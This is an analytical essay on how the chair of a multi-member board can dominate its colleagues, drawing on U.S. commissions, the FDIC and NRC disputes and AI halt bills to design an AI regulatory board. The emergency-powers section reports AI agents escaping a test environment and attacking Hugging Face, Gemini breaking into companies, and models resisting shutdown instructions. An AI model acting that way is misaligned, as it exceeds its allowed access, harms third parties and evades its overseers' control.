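*Reorganization Plan No. 8 of 1950* did much the same for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Both plans also let the President choose the chair, a choice the commissioners had previously made. Only Congress can undo these transfers. The other commissioners can set policies that bind the chair and refuse to approve a unit head, but they can't vote to take over hiring.

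The Senate rejected similar plans for the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), partly for fear of "one-man agencies". Phillips finds this odd, since the plans it did not reject would have had the same effect, and suspects that lobbying by the regulated companies explains the different outcomes.

He also argues that the plans had a far greater effect than Congress intended, because commissions changed how they made policy. In 1950 they made it mostly by deciding cases, as a panel of judges does, and a commissioner with a few aides could write an opinion. In the 1960s and 1970s they turned to general rules, and the courts began to demand a detailed justification for each one. Writing a major rule now takes technical experts, economists and lawyers, all of whom answer to the chair. The other members have one to five aides each, or none. They can vote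 down the chair's rule, but they can't realistically write one of their own that would survive in court. An AI commission would probably have a severe version of this problem, because a rule on dangerous capabilities would depend on test data that only its staff or contractors could produce.

### What a board can hand over by its own vote

A board can also delegate by resolution if its statute allows it. Under the U.S. Code's *Delegation of functions by Commission*, the SEC may transfer any of its functions by published order to a division, a single commissioner, an administrative law judge or an employee. The main exception is rulemaking, since the commission itself must adopt "general rules as distinguished from rules of particular applicability" (Legal Information Institute). A rule for all stockbrokers therefore needs a vote of the commissioners, but one official may settle a matter that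 concerns a single firm.

A companion provision, *Transfer of functions with respect to assignment of personnel to chairman*, lets the chair choose which staff or commissioners carry out the functions the commission has delegated. Members who vote to delegate a function therefore don't control who receives it.

This division suits a regulator of thousands of firms, which exercises most of its power through general rules. It would suit an AI board less well because there are only a few frontier developers, and one approval might matter more than any rule. Approving a model is a decision about one company, so if Congress copied the SEC's text, the five members would have to vote on testing standards but could let the chair decide every release. A law for an AI board should also prohibit delegating the first approval of a new frontier model.

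In principle, a majority of the board can take back a delegated power by passing another resolution. At the SEC, a single commissioner's vote can bring a delegated action before the full commission. These protections work only if members know which decisions others are making for them, and the person using a delegated power can often choose which decisions it covers. The FCC let its enforcement staff handle penalties of up to $100,000 without the commissioners. In 2005, according to a congressional report that Phillips cites, the FCC's chair reduced a proposed $1.3 million fine against T-Mobile to exactly $100,000 so that the full commission would not review it. A chair with authority to clear "minor updates" to AI models could likewise describe a large change as minor.

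### Empty seats and old habits

Vacancies give the chair more power without a board vote, and only new appointments reverse this. While a board lacks a quorum, the chair still controls staff and spending, and can direct investigations and issue guidance without risk of a majority objecting.

A dominant chair may also help create the vacancies. In *Disappearing Commissioners*, Feinstein and Zaring (2024) describe a wave of resignations by members other than the chair while chairs were becoming more dominant. Those members' average time in office fell from 6.0 years in the 1980s to 3.9 in the 2010s. Feinstein and Zaring suspect the two trends are related, and Phillips agrees. If they are right, members with little to do leave early, and the chair then has fewer colleagues to persuade. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because better pay elsewhere could also draw commissioners away.

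Habit is the hardest route to notice because no document records the change. The bylaws of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, let its chair schedule and preside over board meetings. FDIC officials came to read this as letting the chair set the agenda too, although the bylaws do not mention agendas. The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, describes this history in *Authority of a Majority of the FDIC Board to Present Items* (2022) and accepts that a board's acquiescence can help to settle what its chair may do.

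Habit can also limit a chair. Truman's plans gave chairs of regulatory agencies the power to make certain decisions themselves. Ten years later, in 1960, James Landis reviewed the agencies for President-elect Kennedy and complained that some chairs were still referring those decisions to their colleagues for fear of upsetting them.

### How choosing an evaluator can settle a release

The usual way to limit a chair's power is to divide decisions by type. Administrative decisions concern staff, contracts and money, procedural ones concern the order and timing of the board's work, and substantive ones determine what companies may do. On an AI board, hiring an outside evaluator would seem administrative, setting the test dates would seem procedural, and approving a release would be substantive. The chair could make administrative and procedural decisions, and the members would vote on substantive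 ones.

The first decision can largely determine the third. Suppose a model is dangerous and the chair must choose between a thorough evaluator, who would discover the danger 80% of the time, and a cheaper one, who would discover it 40% of the time. The five members always refuse a model that fails the evaluation. If the model passes, each member independently votes to refuse it 10% of the time. If approval requires three votes, the board stops the model 80.2% of the time with the thorough evaluator and 40.5% of the time with the cheaper one.

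If the chair picks the cheaper evaluator and the members, feeling uneasy, raise the threshold for approval from three votes to four, they stop the model 44.9% of the time. In this example the contract matters about nine times as much as the voting rule, though most people would call the contract a detail. The chair may have meant no harm, since saving public money is part of the job.

Decisions can also pass to the chair through timing. Suppose it takes ten weeks to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the law allows a release after twelve weeks unless the board objects. If the chair starts the test four weeks after the developer files, the results will arrive two weeks after the deadline. Before the deadline, the members can only object without the results or allow the release. The delay may have a good reason, such as a busy laboratory.

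Government lawyers have recognised that administration and policy overlap. In an earlier opinion, on the board that investigates chemical accidents, the Office of Legal Counsel gave daily administration to the chair and policy to the board. If they disagree about which category a matter falls into, the board's view prevails unless it is unreasonable. In 1974 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, similarly thought that awarding contracts was a chair's job but that some contracts affect matters for which the whole commission is responsible. A contract to test frontier models surely does. A board could sort its decisions by asking whether a different choice might change how members later vote. If it might, the members should make the choice themselves, even if it looks administrative.

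### Agendas, staff and the reports that members see

For *Commission Chairs*, Phillips (2023) read the statutes of 82 federal commissions to find out who controls the agenda and the staff. Members other than the chair had any legal power over the agenda at only 14 of them, and the Federal Election Commission was the only one where a single member could raise any subject. An SEC commissioner can demand a review of an action staff took under delegated authority, but has no similar right when the chair decides not to act.

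Phillips classes 49 of the 82 commissions as "strong-chair", including 21 of the 23 that regulate private business. These numbers need some care because they are based on statutes, not on observing commissions at work. For 12 of the 49, the statute doesn't specify who runs the agency, and Phillips assumes that the chair does, partly from personal knowledge of several of them. Without those 12, the strong-chair group falls to 37 commissions, fewer than half of the total, and includes 15 of the 23 regulators, which is still a majority but no longer nearly all.

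Even the order in which a board takes up cases can matter. When the economist Alfred Kahn became chair of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then decided where airlines could fly, he moved two applications ahead of others that had arrived earlier, leaving the two applicants with little or no competition on their routes. An AI board that reviewed rival models one at a time would give its chair a similar power over which reached the market first.

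Control of staff lets a chair influence votes long before they happen. The SEC's chair generally chooses its director of enforcement, whose staff investigate companies and negotiate settlements. The other commissioners usually see a settlement only once the company has agreed to it. A former SEC official told Phillips that the commissioners then face heavy pressure to approve it, because refusing wastes the staff's work and upsets the company's expectations. Members of an AI board would feel the same pressure if staff had spent three months agreeing on release conditions with a developer.

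Much of what staff do never comes to a vote. They answer companies' questions, publish guidance and tell firms which practices they won't recommend prosecuting. None of this has the force of law, but companies tend to follow it because they don't want to risk the consequences of ignoring it. A chair who can't win three votes for a rule can often get some of its effect this way.

The budget shapes the evidence that members will have a year or two later. If the chair proposes two engineers to study cyberattacks and twenty to study chemical weapons, and the members approve the total without looking at how it is divided, they will have little evidence about cyberattacks when a model with unusual hacking skills is developed. The SEC's commissioners have the right to revise such a proposal, but to do so well they would need to know what the staff could have done with more people.

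A chair can also decide which results the members see. Suppose the chair commissions three independent reports on a dangerous model, each with a 60% chance of identifying the danger. If the members see all three, their chance of being warned is 94%. If the chair passes on only the most reassuring report, their chance of being warned falls to 22%, because all three reports would have to identify the danger. The report they read would still be honest work by a competent evaluator. A summary that gives one sentence to the worrying report and two pages to the others could do nearly as much damage.

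Members also need time to read a draft before they vote on it. The SEC's chair traditionally circulates a draft rule thirty days before the vote, while the custom at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission is seven days. The explanation attached to a major rule can run to hundreds of pages, so allowing only a week gives a great advantage to the people who wrote it.

Phillips concludes that an outside interest that won over only the chair could get helpful guidance and prevent unwelcome votes, but could not get a new rule without a majority. If a model can go ahead unless an AI board objects, preventing a vote could be enough to let it through.

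### The FDIC majority that could not publish its own request

In late 2021, three of the FDIC's four directors tried to act without its chair, Jelena McWilliams, whom President Trump had appointed. The fifth seat on the board was vacant. The three directors, Martin Gruenberg, Rohit Chopra and Michael Hsu, were Democrats. They wanted to ask the public for comments on the rules for bank mergers, a step that would not in itself have changed any rule.

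Chopra said he tried several times, without success, to have the agency's staff review a draft, as the National Law Review's *FDIC chair blocks majority vote to begin review bank merger act rules* recounts. McWilliams proposed a different text, according to The New York Times, and the others quickly rejected it. The three then voted in writing between 23 November and 7 December, according to Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of FDIC Governance Dispute* (2021). McWilliams did not vote, because she considered the procedure invalid.

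When Chopra and Gruenberg announced the result on 9 December, a statement on the FDIC's website denied that the agency had approved any such document. Its general counsel refused to let the request appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Five days later, at a public meeting, Chopra moved to add the vote by three of the four directors to the minutes. McWilliams ruled him out of order on her lawyers' advice, according to American Banker's *FDIC board members spar publicly as rift deepens*.

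Citing custom, McWilliams claimed that no directors had tried to go around the chair in the agency's 80-year history, according to American Banker's *Rep. Waters to FDIC chair*. A letter to the President, published by the Senate Banking Committee, supported her and maintained that the FDIC had held no vote. Rep. Maxine Waters, who then led the House committee on financial services, replied that Congress had required the vote of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's chair before the Council could place a company under special supervision. The FDIC's statute has no such requirement, she argued, so Congress had apparently not meant the FDIC's chair to have a veto.

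McWilliams announced her resignation on 31 December, and Gruenberg became acting chair, according to American Banker's *DOJ backs Democrats in FDIC board struggle*. In March 2022 the FDIC's general counsel asked the Office of Legal Counsel who had been right, and in July the office sided with the majority. The statute gives the FDIC's powers to its board and only a few specific tasks to the chair. The office accepted that the chair could draw up an agenda, but not that this power let the chair stop a majority from adding to it. A company's chief executive can't overrule its directors either. Two of the directors could also have called a special meeting under the bylaws.

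The opinion's reading of the statute is hard to fault, although it came from a Democratic administration at the request of an agency that a Democrat was by then running. Zoe Sagalow (2022), a reporter at S&P Global, thought it could help majorities prevail over chairs in future. But the opinion deals only with majorities, not with a single member who wants a vote. It also assumes, without deciding, that a board might give its chair the power to block a majority, provided the board could take that power back. As Phillips points out, it does not explain how members could force a vote if a chair refused to hold one.

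The majority gained control of the agency because the chair left, not because it won the legal argument. The opinion came eight months after the written vote began. If the three directors had been objecting to an AI model under a law that allowed release unless the board objected by a deadline, people would have been using the model for most of those eight months.

A later dispute at the FDIC, over investment funds that own banks, shows how much the staff mattered. One director, Jonathan McKernan, put forward a five-page proposal that asked staff to draw up a plan. Chopra put forward 26 pages of draft regulation, ready to publish. Unlike in 2021, the chair supported him, and Phillips concludes that the agency's staff almost certainly wrote the draft.

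### How open-meeting laws move work to the chair

Members who disagree with their chair need to talk to one another, but open-meeting laws restrict when they may do so. Under the federal Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, a group of commissioners large enough to take official action can generally deliberate on the commission's business only at a meeting that is announced and open to the public. They can vote to close a meeting for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or classified information.

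On a five-member board with a quorum of three, two members can discuss a case in private but three can't. A biologist on the board could raise a worrying test result with its security engineer over lunch, but not if the board's lawyer joined them. On a three-member board with a quorum of two, even two members couldn't discuss a case in private.

The chair can discuss the case with the staff at any time, and staff can take a draft from office to office to collect each member's reaction. Much of the bargaining then happens through people who work for the chair, and members have little chance to develop an alternative together. They are also less likely to learn facts that only one of them knows, since few people like to raise a half-formed worry in front of reporters and the company concerned.

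The amount of work that moves to the chair for this reason is uncertain. Phillips mentions the Act only briefly, to argue that private debate is unlikely to make up for debates that a chair keeps off the public agenda, and doesn't measure the effect. Members of a five-seat board can still talk in pairs, and they can vote in writing without meeting, as the FDIC's directors did.

California's open-meeting law for state bodies, the Bagley-Keene Act, is stricter because it also stops a majority from discussing business through a series of separate conversations or through go-betweens. Staff may brief members one at a time but may not tell one member what another thinks. The staff of a state AI board under this law could therefore know every member's doubts while each member knew only their own.

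Without these laws, three members could settle a case privately, the other two would learn the result at the meeting, and the public would never hear the real reasons. An AI board could keep most of the laws' benefits and still let its members talk if it held regular closed sessions on sensitive test results, invited every member and kept a full record.

### What the case for a strong chair justifies

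Defenders of strong chairs can point to agencies without them, where staff could get conflicting orders. An investigator can't do her job if one commissioner tells her to open a case and another tells her to drop it. Landis also argued that Congress and the public could judge an agency more easily if one person answered for how it ran, and he complained that hardly anyone knew who chaired the Interstate Commerce Commission. Phillips accepts part of this argument. He writes that with a strong chair, Congress can question one person about the agency's work and still hear from other members if something has gone wrong.

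The 1949 committee predicted that able people would be more willing to serve as ordinary members once a chair had taken over the paperwork. The resignations since then suggest otherwise, and a young professor told Phillips that their dean would never accept any seat but the chair's.

A better argument for delegating decisions to the chair is that it saves experts' time. Suppose a five-member board decides by majority and receives forty routine updates and ten difficult cases a year. Each update takes three hours to read, so reading them all takes each member 120 hours, or three working weeks. Suppose also that each member, judging independently, is right about 99% of updates and 70% of difficult cases. If the chair decides the updates alone, the board makes about 0.4 more mistakes a year, because a majority of five would have made almost none. But the other four members save 480 hours between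 them. If extra time allowed all five to raise their accuracy on the difficult cases to 75%, the board's mistakes on those would fall from 1.6 a year to 1.0. Delegation would then be worthwhile even if mistakes on routine updates were as serious as mistakes on difficult cases, which they usually aren't. To free the chair's time as well, the board could pass the updates on to senior staff. Delegating the difficult cases would increase mistakes, because the chair alone would make nearly twice as many on them as the full board.

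Phillips objects to strong chairs mainly because they can prevent a majority from governing. He doubts that debate among equals improves decisions much. On a commission with three progressives and two conservatives, he argues, the three can settle every vote among themselves, and staff and other agencies will argue over a policy no matter who signs it. His doubt is probably justified on questions where members vote by party, but less so on questions of fact, such as what a model can do.

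The arguments for a strong chair therefore justify letting the chair hire most staff, assign their work, spend money within an approved budget and decide cases under a standard so clear that colleagues would nearly always agree, but not letting the chair alone choose evaluators, decide which tests a model must pass or define a minor update. Members could settle those matters at one or two meetings a year, so leaving them to the chair saves the experts hardly any time. The chair can also run the board well without the power to keep a majority from voting. Phillips would let chairs keep running their agencies but make it easy for the other members to overrule or replace them.

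## When one officer may act alone in an emergency

In an emergency, the other board members may have no time to overrule the chair, or even to vote. This is the best argument for letting one person act alone. Its strength depends on how quickly the board can act and how quickly anyone learns of the danger.

### How fast a board would have to be

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July 2026, after leaving the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this the next day, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

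A federal board must normally give at least a week's notice of a meeting. If an AI board had learned of the attack the moment it began and given the usual notice, it would have met on 18 July, five days after the attack ended. If it had first learned of the attack from Hugging Face's disclosure, it would have met on 23 July.

Boards can act faster than these dates suggest. The open-meeting law lets a majority of members shorten the notice, and members can vote in writing without meeting. Three commissioners could have acted by telephone the same day. The longer delay came from not knowing whom to stop, since until 20 July neither a board nor a single officer had good grounds to send OpenAI an order. Other incidents took even longer to emerge. According to KTVU, Google reported on 18 September that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May. A week's notice for a board meeting would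 have added little to that four-month delay.

An emergency power therefore helps most when officials already know which model is dangerous and its developer won't stop it. In July, OpenAI itself moved to contain the agents once it knew they were responsible. Another developer might dispute the evidence or refuse to give up the revenue, and a delay of a few days could then matter a great deal.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

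The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the best test case for a board whose chair can take over in an emergency. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. Over the next few days, the five commissioners discussed evacuation based on incomplete and contradictory reports. The chair, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and the state's governor to blind men staggering around making decisions, and a single officer deciding alone would have had the same poor information.

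President Carter asked a commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1979 it recommended replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator whom the President could dismiss. Kemeny's commission was concerned about more than slow decisions in a crisis. It had concluded that the NRC, as then organised and staffed, could not keep nuclear plants acceptably safe.

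President Carter kept the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners but strengthened the chair. His Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 gives the chair all the commission's functions in an emergency "concerning a particular facility or materials licensed or regulated by the Commission". These include declaring the emergency, issuing orders, deciding specific policies and advising the public. The chair may delegate these powers to another commissioner or to staff. The chair must follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the other commissioners informed as far as conditions allow and give them a complete report after the emergency.

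The plan doesn't define an emergency or limit how long one can last, and it doesn't require the other four members to vote on the chair's actions, even afterwards. Since the full report is due only when the emergency ends, a chair who prolongs the emergency also postpones the report.

### The dispute over Gregory Jaczko

After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, the NRC's chair, Gregory Jaczko, used the emergency powers to direct the agency's response. On 16 March the NRC advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave, although Japan had ordered people out only within 20 kilometres (about 12 miles). The same day, Jaczko told Congress that a pool of spent fuel at the plant had no water left, which proved to be wrong. His mistake was at least a cautious one, and people who had left unnecessarily could return.

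Jaczko's critics in Congress objected that the plan covers only facilities the NRC regulates, which don't include Japanese reactors. They also complained that he hadn't formally declared an emergency or clearly told his colleagues he was using the powers. Jaczko maintained that he acted within his authority and that the plan required no declaration. The text supports him on the declaration, but his use of the powers for a foreign plant stretched its wording. In its 2014 spending law, Congress required an NRC chair who starts using the emergency powers to tell the other commissioners and Congress within a day and explain why.

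In June 2011 the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported on a different, non-emergency matter. In October 2010 Jaczko had told staff to begin closing down their review of Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. He had once worked for Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, the project's leading opponent. The inspector general found that Jaczko had acted within his budget authority but had not been forthcoming with his colleagues. He had told three of them varying amounts about his plans, and two of them did not fully understand what his budget memo would do. The inspector general also found that, because Jaczko decided which matters counted as policy, the other members could not be sure they were seeing everything they should.

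In October 2011 all four of Jaczko's colleagues, two from each party, wrote to the White House accusing him of bullying senior staff, ordering staff to withhold or change information meant for the commission, and ignoring the majority's wishes. Jaczko denied bullying anyone. He attributed the conflict to his passion for safety and his colleagues' misunderstanding of the chair's legal role, and said the majority was often less protective of safety than he thought necessary. Rep. Edward Markey, for whom he had once worked, published a report accusing the four of trying to delay and weaken reforms after Fukushima.

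Both accounts may be partly true, because a chair can be right about safety and still mislead colleagues. Jaczko's colleagues could still outvote him, and in February 2012 they did so by four votes to one to approve two new reactors in Georgia. He announced his resignation three months later.

The findings therefore count more against a chair's everyday control of information than against emergency powers. But members who rely on the chair for information in ordinary times will rely on the chair even more in a crisis, including to find out whether a crisis exists.

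### Acting quickly without relying on the chair

Congress requires several members of the Federal Reserve Board to approve emergency loans to firms outside the ordinary banking system. The Board has seven seats, and at least five members must vote to authorise such loans. If fewer than five members are in office, all of them must agree. If some members can't be reached, those who are available can act if there are at least two and they all agree. They must also find that action is necessary to prevent or limit serious harm to the economy, that they have used every available means of contacting the others, and that the decision can't wait.

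Congress added these exceptions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Alan Greenspan, the chair of the Federal Reserve Board, was on a flight from Europe. In March 2008 one of the Board's five members was travelling, so the other four used an exception to authorise credit for the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Since 2010 the Board has also needed the Treasury Secretary's approval for an emergency lending programme. A similar rule for AI would let two commissioners halt a model by telephone, even at night.

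At the SEC, one commissioner serves as duty officer and can exercise nearly all of the commission's powers, except making general rules, when a matter is too urgent to wait for a meeting. As far as feasible, the job rotates weekly among the members other than the chair, so the person who can act alone is usually not the person who runs the staff. The disadvantage for an AI board would be that a lawyer might be on duty when someone reports that a model is helping to design a pathogen.

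The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which consists mainly of the heads of financial regulators, has a much stricter rule. It can place a company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision only if two thirds of the voting members in office agree, including the chair, who is the Treasury Secretary. That takes seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled. The chair can block a decision but can't make one alone, even in an emergency. In an emergency, the same majority can skip the usual advance hearing, but the Council must notify the company within 24 hours, and the company then has ten days to request a hearing. Lifting the supervision takes the same vote.

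Suppose people report possible dangers from AI models, some real and some not. Each member of a five-member board, judging independently, would halt the model in 70% of cases where the danger is real and in 20% of false alarms.

| Who must agree to a halt | Real dangers halted | False alarms halted |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 70% | 20% |
| Both of two available members | 49% | 4% |
| Three of five members | 84% | 6% |
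| Four of five members, including the chair | 46% | 0.5% |
| Any one of five members | 99.8% | 67% |

A majority of the full board catches more real dangers and orders fewer wrongful halts than one officer, so the officer's only advantage is speed. The Federal Reserve's exception prevents most wrongful halts but misses half of the real dangers when only two members are available. That trade-off makes sense for lending public money, where refusing is the cautious choice, but less sense for stopping a dangerous model. The Council's rule has the same problem and is no faster. If any member could order a halt alone, the board would stop nearly all real dangers but also two thirds of safe models. Giving that power to one duty officer at a time avoids most of those wrongful halts.

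### Who could order a halt under the AI proposals

None of the main federal proposals would have a board vote on an emergency halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. Nobody else in the federal government, including the President, could restrict a model for the same reason.

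The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance warning to the developer if the danger were too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer and would have 30 days to decide the case. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding based on current facts.

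Until the Secretary issued a final order, no court could review the provisional order except on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington could then review the final order, and through it the provisional one. If the Secretary halted a model for six weeks and then let the order lapse, the developer might never get ordinary court review. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order without materially different facts, and would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days. These limits are useful, but for the first 45 days the developer could appeal only to the official who gave the order. A vote by four or five other people would help most during that period. Trahan's November revision may change these rules.

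Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order to a developer after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending certain accounts to a complete shutdown. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer would also have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

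This power would apply only after a covered incident. One kind of incident requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but others require no harm, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. Broadband Breakfast therefore doubts that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and one could argue that the agents left that environment when they broke into another company. But the bill covers technology that a company makes available to others, and an unreleased model does not easily fit that description. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, but only if the expected harm is catastrophic.

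Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a federal judge, and only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to meet a similar threshold of deaths, injuries or damage and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from a hasty or vindictive Secretary, but a judge would know less about AI than an expert board would. A judge could still act quickly, since federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, if necessary without first hearing the other side. Much would depend on how much evidence Commerce had to present.

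On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a broader outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let regulators block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's summary does not specify whether one officer or a board would run the agency, whom it would consult or how a court would review its decisions. Amodei also argues that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, in a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That could leave room for state officials to order halts.

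The outline would give the government much more power than Anthropic's own draft, which limits halts to imminent risks. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, said on social media that the company should now be judged by its actions, since that draft is the only federal bill it has supported. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei has promised to make the outline's principles one of his top priorities, so the next Congress will show whether Bullock is right.

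### Letting one officer stop a model but only the board release it

A law could let one officer stop a model at once but require a board vote before it resumes. The main argument for this rule is that stopping a safe model is easier to undo than failing to stop a dangerous one. The board can let a safe model resume a few days later, but people may die before the board meets if the officer leaves a dangerous one running. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the board cannot later retrieve every copy.

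Let q be the share of alarms that are real, h the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model running, after subtracting its benefits, and c the daily cost of halting a safe one. An officer who halts 70% of real dangers and 20% of false alarms does more good than harm before the board votes if

$$0.7\,q\,h > 0.2\,(1-q)\,c$$

h has to be at least 2.6 times c if one alarm in ten is real, and about 28 times c if only one in a hundred is. Dangers that could kill dozens of people would often meet even the higher threshold, so it is fairly easy to justify letting the officer stop a model for a few days.

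Letting the officer decide how long the halt lasts is harder to justify. Out of 100 alarms, ten of them real, the officer would halt seven dangerous models and 18 safe ones. If the board voted after two days and three votes were enough to release a model, it would release about 17 of the safe models and leave one halted. By then, the 18 safe models would have been halted for a total of 36 days. If they all stayed halted for 45 days, the longest a provisional order could run under the FRONTIER Act, the total would be 810 days.

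The board would mistakenly release about one of the seven dangerous models that the officer stopped. The officer would have ignored the other three of the ten real dangers, so the board should also review alarms that the officer dismissed. Otherwise one person's decision not to act would be as final as in an agency with a single head.

These figures assume that the board judges independently, which is harder after an officer has announced an emergency. Members may hesitate to release a model that a colleague has called dangerous, because they would share the blame for a disaster but not for a delay. If the officer is also the chair, the board may see only the evidence the chair's staff collected to support the halt. The SEC's practice of keeping the chair out of the duty rotation is therefore worth copying. The board could also hear from the developer and a separate evaluator before it votes.

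The main objection to the rule is the harm done by wrongful stops. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw public access entirely, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Bullock says whether the decision was wise depends on how serious the underlying vulnerability was, but he objects that the government improvised with laws written for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. Even a justified halt can harm customers who have built their work around a model, and if some of them are defending computer networks against attack, the halt creates a new danger.

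WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A 45-day order would last slightly longer than six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have feared the delay. But a forced halt could be much more expensive than this delay, which Anthropic chose and which didn't take a product away from paying customers.

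An officer could also use the power without issuing an order. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November. In the days before the sale, an officer who hinted at a halt might have won concessions that had nothing to do with safety. The board could not vote to reverse a threat it never heard about. Limiting the officer to stopping models does not solve this problem, because the threat relies on the power to stop them. Requiring the officer to record every contact with a developer about a possible halt would help, though an officer determined to make threats could leave them out of the record.

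Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a government shutdown power would stop many emergencies and thinks officials are far more likely to misuse it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and then stop trying to do better. The Hugging Face case fits his doubts about timing, because the government would first have needed to know whose agents to stop. The same article relays concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to that attack, but the bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its role.

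The requirement that only the board may release a halted model has a related weakness. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so regulating models case by case could give dangerous work a stamp of approval, Common Dreams reports. A board's vote to resume might give the public more confidence than the evidence supports. To limit this effect, the board could publish what it tested and what it still does not know. It could also allow a model to resume only for certain users or with its most dangerous abilities switched off. The AI Kill Switch Act includes milder measures than a halt, such as slowing a system down or moving essential services to an earlier version. An officer should have to use these if they are enough.

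An officer's temporary halt on a model is hard to resolve when vacancies leave the board without a quorum. If only the board can lift the halt, it continues indefinitely. If the halt expires unless the board confirms it, a dangerous model could return to use. A judge could decide whether to extend the halt while the board lacks a quorum. The developer could then challenge the evidence, and the model would not automatically return to use.

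## Boards, committees and trusts inside the AI companies

A public official can halt a model only after learning that it exists and is dangerous. The directors of the company that built it can act earlier and without a new law. At an AI company, the chief executive is usually the person most like a dominant chair, since he or she runs the staff and decides much of what the directors hear. The companies differ mainly in who, if anyone, can overrule or replace the chief executive.

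### What Delaware law lets directors do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the default rules for their boards. A majority of all the seats makes a quorum, and a majority of the directors present can adopt a decision. On a seven-seat board, four directors make a quorum and three votes can then be enough. The charter or bylaws may require a larger quorum or more votes. The bylaws may also lower the quorum to a third of the seats, unless the charter prevents it. Three directors would then make a quorum on a seven-seat board, and two of them could adopt a decision.

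Directors can act without a meeting only if they all consent in writing. A director who refuses to sign can therefore make the others meet and hear her objections, although they can still outvote her. This rule would have prevented three of the FDIC's four directors from acting in writing without their chair, as they did in 2021.

The rules on committees matter most for AI safety. A board may give a committee all of its powers except those over the bylaws and over matters, such as mergers, on which stockholders must vote. A committee can have a single member, so even a distinguished board could put one officer in charge of safety by handing every release decision to a chief executive who is also a director.

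Directors of an AI company would still have to monitor the dangers of its models. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The stockholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Directors who never asked about dangerous models might face a similar suit, but probably only after the harm had happened.

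A charter can shift power more than bylaws can. It may let one class of stock elect particular directors, and it may give some directors more votes than others. Stockholders can normally remove directors by majority vote without giving a reason, so the people who hold those votes can matter more than any quorum rule.

### The vote that OpenAI's directors could not enforce

In November 2023 a nonprofit board of six had complete legal control of OpenAI and needed no stockholder's approval. On 17 November four of its members, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, removed Sam Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman as chair of the board. Brockman was not at the meeting, as Fan and Nguyen recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). Under Delaware's default rule, a six-member board has a quorum of four, so the four could act without Altman or Brockman,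 but only if all four attended.

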